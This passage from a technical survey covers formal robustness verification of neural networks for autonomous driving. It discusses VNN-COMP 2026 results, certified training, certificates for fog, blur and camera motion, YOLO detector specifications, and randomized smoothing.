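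The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) equals 0 when this clause holds and 1 when it does not. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

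However, the worst case need not be typical. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with known answers, and that four tools decided all of them correctly. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable but its outputs stay the same. This makes the network harder to verify without changing its robustness. A timeout may therefore depend more on how a network is written than on how it behaves.

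Verifying similar images together can save time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces BaVerLy, a complete verifier that analyzes each image separately through the early layers and then merges images that the network processes similarly. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy removes the image that seems responsible and continues with the others. On small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, it averaged 2.3 times the speed of checking images one by one. The speedup would help a carmaker with thousands of images to certify, but it doesn't remove the exponential worst case. Randomized smoothing avoids the case analysis by voting over noisy copies of the image, but its guarantee is only statistical.

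### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on rented computers that cost the same. An instance consists of one network, one specification and a time limit, and the limits in a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 13 tools took part. The organizers scale each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100 points, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

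| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The winner decided 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, a new tool that an AI coding assistant wrote for its developers over two months, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting, decided 46%. These percentages do not predict how a tool would perform on a carmaker's network, because some benchmark designers removed easy instances, others chose small networks, and developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks.

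Progress in verification is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. When researchers first verified them with Reluplex, some runs took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within a time limit of just under two minutes per instance.

Wrong results remain common among the weaker tools. Agate produced 955, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug. NeuralSAT produced 86 on one benchmark of text classifiers. It decided 963 of the 1,080 instances there correctly but scored zero, because the penalty for a wrong result is 15 times the points for a correct one.

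A clean record is weaker evidence of soundness than it may seem, because the organizers check counterexamples but not proofs. SobolBox reports a property as proved when it finds no violation among the outputs it has sampled and searched. Its developer describes these results as unsound, yet the competition accepted 204 of them as correct. ACT, which had ten wrong results elsewhere, claimed proofs for all 200 instances of an image benchmark on which the winner proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check. A safety case that relies on a verifier also needs proofs that can be checked independently.

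Rounding errors can also change a verifier's result. In the small example, the minimum margin at a radius of 0.175 is exactly 0, so tiny rounding errors determine whether a computer finds a violation. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs. If the output breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organizers no longer treat the result as evidence against a tool that reports a proof.

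### The traffic-sign benchmark

A self-driving car has to find a traffic sign in the camera image and then identify it. In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) test networks that do the identification. The networks are binarized, meaning that nearly all their weights, and most of the values passed between layers, are either −1 or +1. Such networks suit the small, low-power computers found in vehicles. The largest of the three takes up 226 KiB, compared with 6,932 KiB if it were stored in ordinary 32-bit numbers.

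That network classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly. The other two, which use smaller images, reach 95.28% and 81.54%. *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) reports 99.46% for the best ordinary networks. The largest network's accuracy falls to 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though the tests include only sign types that also occur in the German set. A certificate for a German image would not rule out these additional errors on Belgian and Chinese signs.

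For each network, Postovan and Erașcu picked three test images at random and set five radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness steps. This made 45 instances, each with an eight-minute limit. They report that none of the tools in the 2022 competition could handle the networks. In 2023, four of seven tools produced answers. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered 39 instances, but the organizers penalized three of those answers because they were wrong or lacked a counterexample.

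In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 instances without a penalty. Vibecheck refuted 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved a single instance.

The 36 counterexamples are solid evidence that these networks are fragile. An image with no counterexample at any radius would leave five instances open, and only nine are open in total, so at least eight of the nine images have a counterexample at some radius. But the overall results do not show how many counterexamples involve a change of only one step, which would be far more worrying than a change of 15.

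The tools proved none of the 45 specifications. At most nine of these can be true, so the tools missed at most nine proofs, and perhaps none.

Binarized networks are also unusually hard to bound. With a ReLU, the gap between the function and its upper line shrinks as the perturbation set shrinks. A binarized network uses a step function that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so if a sum can fall slightly on either side of zero, the output can take either value, no matter how small the perturbation. Size alone does not explain the difficulty, because in the same competition alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the traffic-sign networks have at most 1.8 million. However, some of the VGG16 instances changed only one pixel, which makes them much easier.

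The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about ordinary traffic-sign networks, and nine images are too few to estimate how often even these three networks would fail on the road. It does show that a network can be accurate, compact and well suited to a car's computer but still be a poor candidate for certification.

### Certified training and its price

Engineers can make proofs easier by including the verifier's bounds in training. Ordinary training rewards a network for a large margin on each training image, and certified training adds a reward for a large lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. Because training repeats this calculation millions of times, most methods use interval bounds, which take little compute. Interval bounds alone tend to restrict the network too much, so MTL-IBP, the method behind the results below, combines them with attacked images.

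The small example suggests why making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. Raising the constant in the margin from 0.15 to 0.21 would lift the interval bound at radius 0.1 from −0.05 to 0.01, which is enough for a proof. But the constant applies to every image, so the network would be more likely to misclassify images of the other class. Training adjusts many weights at once and can find better compromises, but the network must still lose some of its ability to respond to small differences.

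For six networks with certified training, Ladner and colleagues give the results of running alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Network and radius | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
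| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Certification at 2/255 lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points from the 91.27% that Mao and colleagues reached with ordinary training, which nearly doubles the error rate on unaltered images. At 8/255, the loss is 34 points. The loss has shrunk, though. At 2/255, the standard-width network has both higher test accuracy and higher certified accuracy than the one Mao and colleagues trained with the same method.

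For a car, such a trade could do more harm than good, because the extra errors affect ordinary images. A driving network that misses twice as many pedestrians in clear weather would be more dangerous, whatever its certified accuracy. But these figures come from small photographs in ten classes, and the increase in errors could be larger or smaller for a pedestrian detector.

Timeouts also make networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wider network appears less robust by almost six points. But if every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would be the more robust one, with 74.61% against 72.62%. Those timeouts alone used more than 16 days of computing time. Longer time limits or better verifiers could reverse the ranking without any change to the networks.

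Chance in training adds to the uncertainty. Among the ten digit classifiers that Le and Cao trained with different seeds, the highest and lowest shares of certified images differed by about 83 percentage points. This may be partly because the average share fell steeply as the radius grew, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. These radii differ by only about half a brightness step, so a slight shift in the radius at which a network fails greatly changes the share of images certified. On images of frost on Mars, results varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 11.8 points.

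Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each was between 2 and 10 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, so some of these gains may be due to chance. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less from seed to seed.

Engineers could respond by training several networks and keeping the one with the most certificates. Each of its certificates would be valid, since a proof does not depend on how the network was chosen. However, the share of certified images might not carry over to new ones. When Le and Cao split their test images in half, the digit classifiers that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31. A carmaker that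 selects a network this way should count its certificates again on images that were not used to choose it.

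## Which changes in the scene a certificate can cover

Most of the proofs described so far let every pixel value change independently by a few brightness steps. A verifier can also work with other sets of images, as long as it can compute limits on each pixel's value. Engineers could therefore ask for a proof about fog, a tilted camera or a smudge on the lens. Their choice of set largely determines how useful the certificate is, because the proof covers only the images in that set.

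### What a pixel ball contains

A pixel ball contains all images within a radius ε of a given picture. If the sky above a street has a brightness of 230 by day and 10 at night, ε must be at least 220/255 for a ball around the daytime picture to include the same street at night.

No useful network can be robust at a radius of 128/255 or more. Every stored pixel value, from 0 to 255, is within 128 steps of 127, so a ball of that radius around any picture contains the same gray picture, with every value set to 127. To be robust around both a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road, the network would have to classify the gray picture as both "pedestrian" and "background".

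A small ball avoids this contradiction but excludes ordinary changes in light. If the exposure rises by 10%, a pixel value of 200 becomes 220, and this change is ten times the maximum that a radius of 2/255 allows.

Small balls suit changes that people would not notice. Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving*, evaluate driving networks against such changes. Their framework finds weaknesses and gives probabilistic guarantees, which leave some chance that an image in the set causes a failure. Ghalan and colleagues point out that this work leaves large physical changes, such as a drop in overall light, unresolved.

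### Sets with few free parameters

One of the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified takes a color image of 84 by 28 pixels, so a pixel ball around one image has 7,056 free values. They replaced the ball with a family of images controlled by one number, the strength of the weather. The table gives formulas for this and other changes to an image of that size, where x is the original image, x′ is the changed image, and p is a pixel's position.

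| Change | Formula | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Any change up to ε | x′ = x + δ, with every value of δ between −ε and ε | 7,056 |
| Brightness and contrast | x′ = ax + b | 2 |
| Rotation and shift within the image | x′(p) = x(q), where q is p rotated and shifted back | 3 |
| Camera movement, flat scene | x′(p) = x(H⁻¹p) | Up to 6 |
| Blur of one fixed shape | x′ = (1 − t)x + t·blur(x) | 1 |
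| Patch of 10 by 10 pixels | x′ = patch inside a square, x elsewhere | 300, plus 2 for its position |
| Fog | x′ = τx + (1 − τ)A, with τ = e^(−βd) | 2 |
| Learned change | x′ = g(x, z) | As many as z has entries |

Having few parameters helps because the verifier can split their ranges. Splitting one parameter's range into 100 parts creates 100 smaller problems, while halving each of 7,056 ranges creates 2^7056, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

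### Brightness and contrast

In the formula x′ = ax + b, a stretches or shrinks the contrast and b makes the whole picture lighter or darker. Both pixels of the small network from the previous section now change together. The original values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the margin is ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.15. If a can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and b from −0.12 to 0.12, the margin becomes

m = 0.2a − ReLU(a + 2b − 1) + 0.15.

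Its smallest value is 0.03, at a = 1.1 and b = 0.12, so the property holds.

These changes move the first pixel by up to 0.18, so a pixel ball that contains them all needs a radius of 0.18. The property is false on that ball, because the margin is −0.01 when both pixels equal 0.58. No permitted change in brightness or contrast could produce this counterexample, because it has no contrast and the permitted changes keep at least 90% of the original contrast.

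Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, developed a method for verifying robustness to changes in color and lighting. They note that such changes alter pixel values too much for methods that cover only images whose pixel values are close to the original's.

The formula applies the same a and b to the whole picture, so it does not describe low sun on one side of the road or a headlight in one corner. Engineers could give each region its own a and b, which would add two parameters per region.

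### Blur, patches and dirt

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbors. If a shaking camera smears the picture sideways over three pixels, the value in column j becomes

x′(j) = (1 − 2t/3)·x(j) + (t/3)·[x(j − 1) + x(j + 1)],

where t runs from 0 for a sharp picture to 1 for an even mix of all three. The image is known, so every value on the right except t is fixed, and x′ changes along a straight line as t grows.

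In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio add a linear layer in front of the network to turn blur parameters into a blurred image, then split the parameter ranges where the bounds are too loose. On several standard benchmarks, their method proves robustness where the baseline certifies nothing. The proof covers only the blur shapes the engineers chose, so a certificate for sideways shake does not cover an image that is out of focus.

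A patch represents a sticker, a leaf on the lens or an object that hides part of a pedestrian. If each pixel can be any color, a 10 by 10 patch has 300 free values, and the verifier has to cover all 1,425 positions where the patch fits in an 84 by 28 image. Restricting the patch to one unknown shade of gray leaves a single free value per position, which makes the proof much easier, but the certificate then doesn't cover patterned stickers.

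Dirt on a car's camera usually lets some light through and has soft edges, so a solid patch models it poorly. A better model would mix each pixel with the dirt's color and include parameters for the smudge's position, size and density. Published certificates for such dirt seem to be rare.

### From a camera movement to limits on each pixel

When a camera rolls around its viewing axis, the picture simply rotates. Most other movements distort it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive pixel limits for such movements when the camera looks at a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or road markings. The mapping between two views of a flat surface is called a homography:

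H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image center, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The surface faces in direction n at distance d. The camera's motion has six free parameters, three angles for R and three shifts for t.

For a camera that only turns sideways by an angle ψ, the horizontal part of their formula simplifies to

u0 = c + f·tan(θ + ψ).

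Here c is the image center, f is the focal length in pixels, θ is the angle between the pixel's line of sight and the camera's axis, and u0 is the position in the original image that supplies the pixel's new value. For a camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, f is 320. Turning this camera by 1 degree moves the center of the image by 5.6 pixels and the edges by about 11.

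As the camera turns, a single pixel may change from black to white and then to gray. Durand and colleagues enclose this curve in four steps:

1. They compute the pixel's value at a number of sample angles, using the four nearest pixels of the original picture.
2. They fit straight lines just below and just above these samples. Between samples, the true curve may still cross a line.
3. They calculate the fastest rate at which the pixel's value can change. This limits how far the curve can cross a line between samples, and they add samples until the limit is tight enough.
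4. They move each line outward by that limit, so the curve provably stays between the lines, and pass the lines for all pixels to a verifier.

The lines depend on the camera angle, so all pixels remain linked to the same movement. But the space between the lines also includes pictures that no camera angle produces. A verifier may return one of these as a counterexample, so a missing certificate does not prove that a real movement would fool the network. To check, engineers can take the angle from the counterexample, compute the true picture at that angle and run the network on it.

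Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of images certified when the camera turns by up to 5 degrees in one direction.

| Movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

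The share of digits certified under sideways turns fell from 76% at 1 degree to 0% at 10 degrees. The traffic-sign networks, apparently the binarized ones from the previous section, also received no certificates for shifts of up to one meter. But the verifier ran out of time on 178 of their instances, and these networks are fragile even under pixel changes, so these results may be weak evidence about ordinary sign classifiers.

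The angles are also only nominal, because the datasets contain small cropped pictures and Durand and colleagues had to estimate the focal length. Their results also depended on how they filled the empty border of a turned picture. At up to 2.5 degrees of yaw, they certified 34% of the CIFAR-10 photographs with a black border and 42% with a mirrored one.

They also tested a network that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. It had no special training for robustness. They certified 16% of its test images for shifts of 10 cm and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

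For a road camera, rotation usually matters more than a small change of position. If the camera described above moves sideways by 1 cm, a pedestrian 10 meters away shifts by about a third of a pixel in the image, while a rotation of 1 degree shifts the pedestrian by 5.6 pixels. This helps verification because the formula for a pure rotation is exact for scenes of any shape. When the camera changes position, a pedestrian shifts more in the image than the buildings behind, so a single homography no longer describes the whole scene.

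### The MetaRoom benchmark

Scenes with depth require a three-dimensional model. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) starts from a dense point cloud, a collection of colored points in space. The method projects the points into images for closely spaced camera positions and uses linear programming to bound every pixel over the whole movement. The guarantee is deterministic, unlike the statistical guarantees in *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues similarly use a renderer to compute an "interval image" that represents everything a camera could see from a region of a synthetic scene, and they refine the image when it is too coarse for a proof.

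One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses MetaRoom, an indoor dataset described in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The networks sort 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 classes while the camera moves along one axis or turns around another. According to Ladner and colleagues, the three best tools each proved 93 of the 100 instances and refuted six. Five other tools each proved or refuted at least 90.

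These results look much better than those of Durand and colleagues, but the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. A 10 cm aluminum bracket grows by about 0.02 mm when it warms by 10 °C, and moving one end by less than 0.001 mm is enough to tilt it by 0.00025 degrees. A camera in a vibrating car almost certainly moves more than this, even if its mounting is perfect.

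In a robot experiment, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lets the camera turn by up to 1 degree and move by up to 1 mm along each axis. These limits are 4,000 and 100 times those in the MetaRoom examples, but the guarantee is only probabilistic. In principle, a verifier could cover ±1 degree of rotation around one axis with 4,000 MetaRoom-sized proofs, but it would need 64 billion per image to cover rotation around all three.

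The benchmark also simplifies camera movement by giving the verifier a lowest and a highest value for each pixel and letting the pixels vary independently within those ranges. This replaces a single camera parameter with 5,376 free values, so the six counterexamples may be pictures that the camera could never take. The proofs are not affected, because the ranges include every picture the camera could take during the movement.

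### Weather

The standard formula for fog mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog:

x′ = τx + (1 − τ)A, with τ = e^(−βd).

A is the fog's own brightness, β is its density, and d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. The distance differs from pixel to pixel, but engineers can measure it beforehand, so only A and β remain as free parameters.

Suppose fog reduces contrast to 5% at 50 meters, and a pedestrian stands 25 meters away. Then τ is 0.22. In clear air, a coat with a brightness of 90 differs from a road with a brightness of 50 by 40 steps. In fog with a brightness of 200, the coat's brightness becomes about 176 and the road's about 167, a difference of only nine steps. The road pixels change by 117 steps, far more than any commonly used pixel ball allows.

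Ghalan and colleagues tried this formula but abandoned it. It reproduced the fog in their driving simulator fairly well, explaining about 85% of the pixel variation in the road area, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Formulas for night failed in the same way. The researchers instead blended clear and foggy pictures rendered from the same camera position.

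Their experience suggests that engineers should compare how the network responds to modeled and real fog, as well as how similar the pictures look. Even if the modeled fog is more severe or affects the network more strongly than real fog, the proof does not cover a real foggy picture that lies outside the modeled set.

### Changes learned from examples

Many changes have no simple formula. Wet asphalt, for instance, reflects lights, darkens the road and hides lane markings at once. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu and colleagues describe such changes with a generative model, a network trained to produce images. The model takes the original picture x and a short list of numbers z and outputs a changed picture g(x, z). The verifier treats this model and the classifier as one large network and checks every z within a given distance of a typical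 value.

VNN-COMP 2026 includes 72 instances of this kind, all with handwritten digits that the model slants. Six tools decided every instance, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. These results show that verifiers can handle the combined network, but they provide little evidence about harder changes, because slanting a digit is a simple geometric operation that engineers could also write as a formula.

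In another benchmark, which is closer to driving, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generative model produces these images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The specification requires the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. Nine tools decided all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

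The weak point is the generative model, because a proof covers only the images it can produce, and these may differ from what a camera would record. If the training images contained no wet asphalt, the model has probably not learned to produce it. The model may also change the scene, for example by blurring out a distant pedestrian. The specification would then require the label "pedestrian" for an image with no pedestrian in it.

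### Does a small set leave out what matters?

A skeptic could argue that sets with one or two parameters are easy to verify only because they omit what makes driving difficult. The choices of Ghalan and colleagues give this argument some support, because the limits of their method restricted which conditions the proof could cover. They excluded rain because the simulator adds random variation over time, which a blend of two pictures cannot represent. They also decided against a dataset that pairs real photographs in bad weather with clear views of the same places, because the two pictures in each pair come from separate drives and differ in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather.

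The set needs to contain the pictures that the car will encounter, and more parameters alone do not ensure this. A pixel ball of radius 2/255 has 7,056 free values but still excludes the picture of the pedestrian in fog.

Supporters can reply that a certificate's scope is at least explicit. If a certificate covers fog up to a stated density but excludes rain, engineers know that they need other evidence for rain, or that the vehicle should not operate in it.

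This reply is sound for conditions that everyone can name, such as rain. It is weaker for differences nobody has noticed, because "fog" in a specification means whatever the formula produces, while real fog is patchy and glows around headlights. A certificate that does not cover these effects could give false confidence because its scope looks so exact.

Engineers can test for such differences by photographing a parked scene before and during fog, finding the fog strength in the model that best fits each foggy picture, and measuring the difference that remains. If that difference is usually below five brightness steps, they could add a pixel ball of that radius to every picture in the fog set. The verifier would then have to handle 7,057 free values instead of one, which would make the proof harder. But the set would contain most of the real pictures, and engineers could take more photographs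 to check how many it still misses.

Combinations of disturbances need their own proofs. One certificate for fog with a level camera and another for a tilted camera in clear air do not cover a tilted camera in fog. To cover that case, the verifier has to enclose every pair of fog and tilt values. If each range is split into 100 parts, that means 10,000 smaller problems, and adding brightness and blur makes it 100 million. Engineers therefore need weather records and driving data to decide which combinations are common enough on a vehicle's routes to justify the computation.

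## Certificates for object detectors and combined sensors

Most of the specifications so far concern networks that give each image a single label. A self-driving car needs an object detector, which also has to locate each object. It outputs a list of boxes, and the number of boxes can vary between images. Engineers have to define what counts as finding a pedestrian before anyone can prove that a detector never misses one.

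### Candidate boxes and suppression

YOLO (You Only Look Once) is a widely used family of detectors. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) divides YOLO's work into two stages. First, a network outputs a fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a position, a width, a height, a confidence score and a probability for every class. Many candidates describe the same object, so the second stage, non-maximum suppression, removes some of them. It discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. If two of the remaining boxes have the same class and overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the higher confidence.

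The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the detector's box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a 20-pixel shift, the IoU falls to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33.

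Evaluations often count a detection as correct if its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.5. This threshold is stricter for distant people. If a pedestrian's box measures 8 by 20 pixels, a three-pixel sideways error lowers the IoU to 0.45.

Because of suppression, a tiny change in confidence can make a detector miss a pedestrian. Suppose it proposes both of the shifted boxes above, with a confidence of 0.80 for the box that is 10 pixels off and 0.79 for the one that is 20 pixels off. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.6 with each other. Liu and colleagues suppress the less confident box when the IoU is 0.45 or higher, so only the closer box remains. If a slight disturbance raises the other box's confidence to 0.81, suppression removes the closer box instead. The remaining box has an IoU of 0.33 with the reference, so the pedestrian counts as missed, even though both candidates still have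 high confidence.

A verifier therefore has to consider both the limits on each box and which boxes could suppress others. Liu and colleagues note that most formal methods leave this stage out.

### Three specifications for a pedestrian

The requirement "the pedestrian is not missed" can mean at least three things. Each specification below must hold for every image in the perturbation set, and each adds a condition to the one above it.

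| Specification | What the detector's final output must contain |
|---|---|
| Any pedestrian box | A box labeled "pedestrian" with confidence above the threshold |
| Overlapping box | Such a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference box |
| Usable distance | Such an overlapping box whose bottom edge is within one pixel of the reference |

"Any pedestrian box" is too weak for a busy street, because the detector could miss a child on the road and still satisfy it by detecting an adult on the sidewalk. "Overlapping box" rules this out if the two people are far enough apart. It corresponds to the absence of "object disappearance", which Liu and colleagues check. In a crowd, one box can overlap two people, so engineers would also have to require a separate box for each person.

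The "usable distance" specification is needed because a car with only a camera may estimate a pedestrian's distance from the point where their feet meet the road. If the camera from the previous section, with a focal length of 320 pixels, is mounted 1.5 meters above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 20 meters away appear 320 × 1.5/20 = 24 pixels below the horizon. Moving the box up by four pixels increases the estimated distance to 24 meters, but for a person 1.7 meters tall, the box still has an IoU of 0.74 with the reference. An error of one pixel changes the estimate by less than a meter.

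None of these specifications prevents false detections. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every picture would always satisfy the "any pedestrian box" specification. Engineers need a separate limit on false detections, which can also affect safety. Uber, for example, had delayed its car's braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

### The YOLO benchmarks

The 2026 verification competition included two sets of detector problems. One uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of its main part. The network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, 845 in total. According to Ladner and colleagues, at least one box must keep predicting the same object, with a confidence above a preset threshold, however the image changes within the allowed limits.

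The condition applies to the network's raw output, before suppression. A proof therefore does not rule out the failure described above, in which a badly placed box removes a good one.

Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64, and PyRAT proved 50. No tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only eight, so most of the proofs needed more than a single pass of bound propagation. These results are encouraging for networks of this size, but the network was trained to resist attacks. The 72 instances were also selected, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of ordinary images a verifier could certify.

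The other benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, is named after a Chinese collection of traffic-sign images. *YOLO-CCA* (2024) describes its 2021 edition as including signs in rain, fog and snow, and at night. The benchmark's networks have about 100,000 parameters, and the verifier considers only two free inputs. In 2026, four tools each decided all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. This is clear progress since *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), in which most instances had an answer from only one tool.

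It is hard to say what the 28 counterexamples mean for driving, because the competition's organizers had not received a description of the property when they published the results. With only two free inputs, the perturbation set must be a narrow family of images, not a pixel ball, but those inputs could represent anything from a change in light to the position of a sticker.

Detectors for road scenes are far larger:

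| Detector | Image size | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Competition YOLO | 52 × 52 | 8,112 |
| Standard YOLO | 640 × 640 | 1,228,800 |
| Pedestrian detectors of Feifel and colleagues | 1024 × 2048 | 6,291,456 |

Shrinking a road image from 1,024 to 52 pixels in height would reduce a pedestrian 100 pixels tall to about five pixels. Production cars may use different image sizes from these research detectors, but probably nothing close to 52 by 52. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a standard YOLO network, about 200 times the 24 GB on the graphics card that most tools used in the competition. The competition's network has not grown recently, since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes one with the same dimensions.

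### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids this memory problem because it only runs the network and never analyzes its weights. For a classifier with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on each copy and count the votes. The class with the most votes is the output.
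3. From the count, compute a cautious lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify every image within the Euclidean radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value at 0.99 is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

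The formula follows from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a cloud around the image. If 99% of the cloud is on the "pedestrian" side of the network's decision boundary, the worst possible boundary is a flat one at a distance of 2.33σ from the image. Moving the image straight toward this boundary by less than 2.33σ leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side, so the majority vote is still "pedestrian".

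With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It limits the combined change across all values in the image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if all of them change equally, each can change by only 0.58/√150,528, which is about 0.4/255, or less than half a brightness step. A single value could change by 148 steps if no others changed. In the fog example from the previous section, road pixels changed by 117 steps, and two values changing by that much would exceed the radius.

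Increasing σ enlarges the radius if the vote stays equally clear, but it also makes objects harder to recognize. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps, while the pedestrian's coat in that fog differed from the road by only nine. A network can average over many pixels and may still recognize the person, but it will probably make more mistakes than without noise.

### Failure probability, abstention and run-time cost

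The certificate can be wrong because p is estimated from a random sample. Suppose engineers accept a failure probability of 0.1% per image. Even if all copies are classified as "pedestrian", they need 688 copies to establish that p is at least 0.99. If they certify 3,000 images, an average of up to three certificates may be false. To be 99.9% confident that all 3,000 are correct, they need 1,484 copies per image, all classified the same way.

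The radius grows slowly with the number of copies. At the same failure probability and with σ = 0.25, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 give 0.95.

If the vote is close, the program has to abstain. With 520 of 1,000 votes for "pedestrian", the lower limit on p is about 0.47, so the sample does not establish which class would win in the long run. An ordinary verifier's "unknown" verdict leaves the network's output unchanged, but a smoothed network that abstains on the road gives the car no label, so engineers have to decide what the car does then. Slowing down is an obvious choice, but frequent abstentions would make the car hard to use.

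The certificate applies to the combination of network, noise and vote, so the car has to run that combination. With 100 copies per image and 30 images a second, each camera would require 3,000 network runs a second. A car's computer can process many copies in parallel, but it would still need far more computing power than for the original network. Using fewer copies reduces the computation, but it also makes the car's vote more likely to differ from the result the certificate covers.

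### Smoothing a camera and a lidar together

A second sensor could make detection more robust, since a disturbance would have to mislead both. But researchers have already built physical attacks that fool camera and lidar at the same time, as Huang, Chu and colleagues note in *COMMIT*. Their method, presented in 2025, provides certificates for detectors that combine the two sensors.

A vote does not work for numbers such as confidence or position, so Huang and colleagues use the median over the noisy copies. If an image changes by a Euclidean distance of σ, the new median confidence is at least the 16th percentile of confidence on noisy copies of the original. If that percentile is 0.83, the smoothed detector's confidence cannot fall below 0.83 for any change of that size.

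Each sensor gets its own noise level. If the camera image changes by Mx and the lidar points by Mp, the combined change, measured in standard deviations, is

√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²).

For example, changes of 0.6 standard deviations in the image and 0.8 in the lidar data combine to 1, so the 16th percentile applies again.

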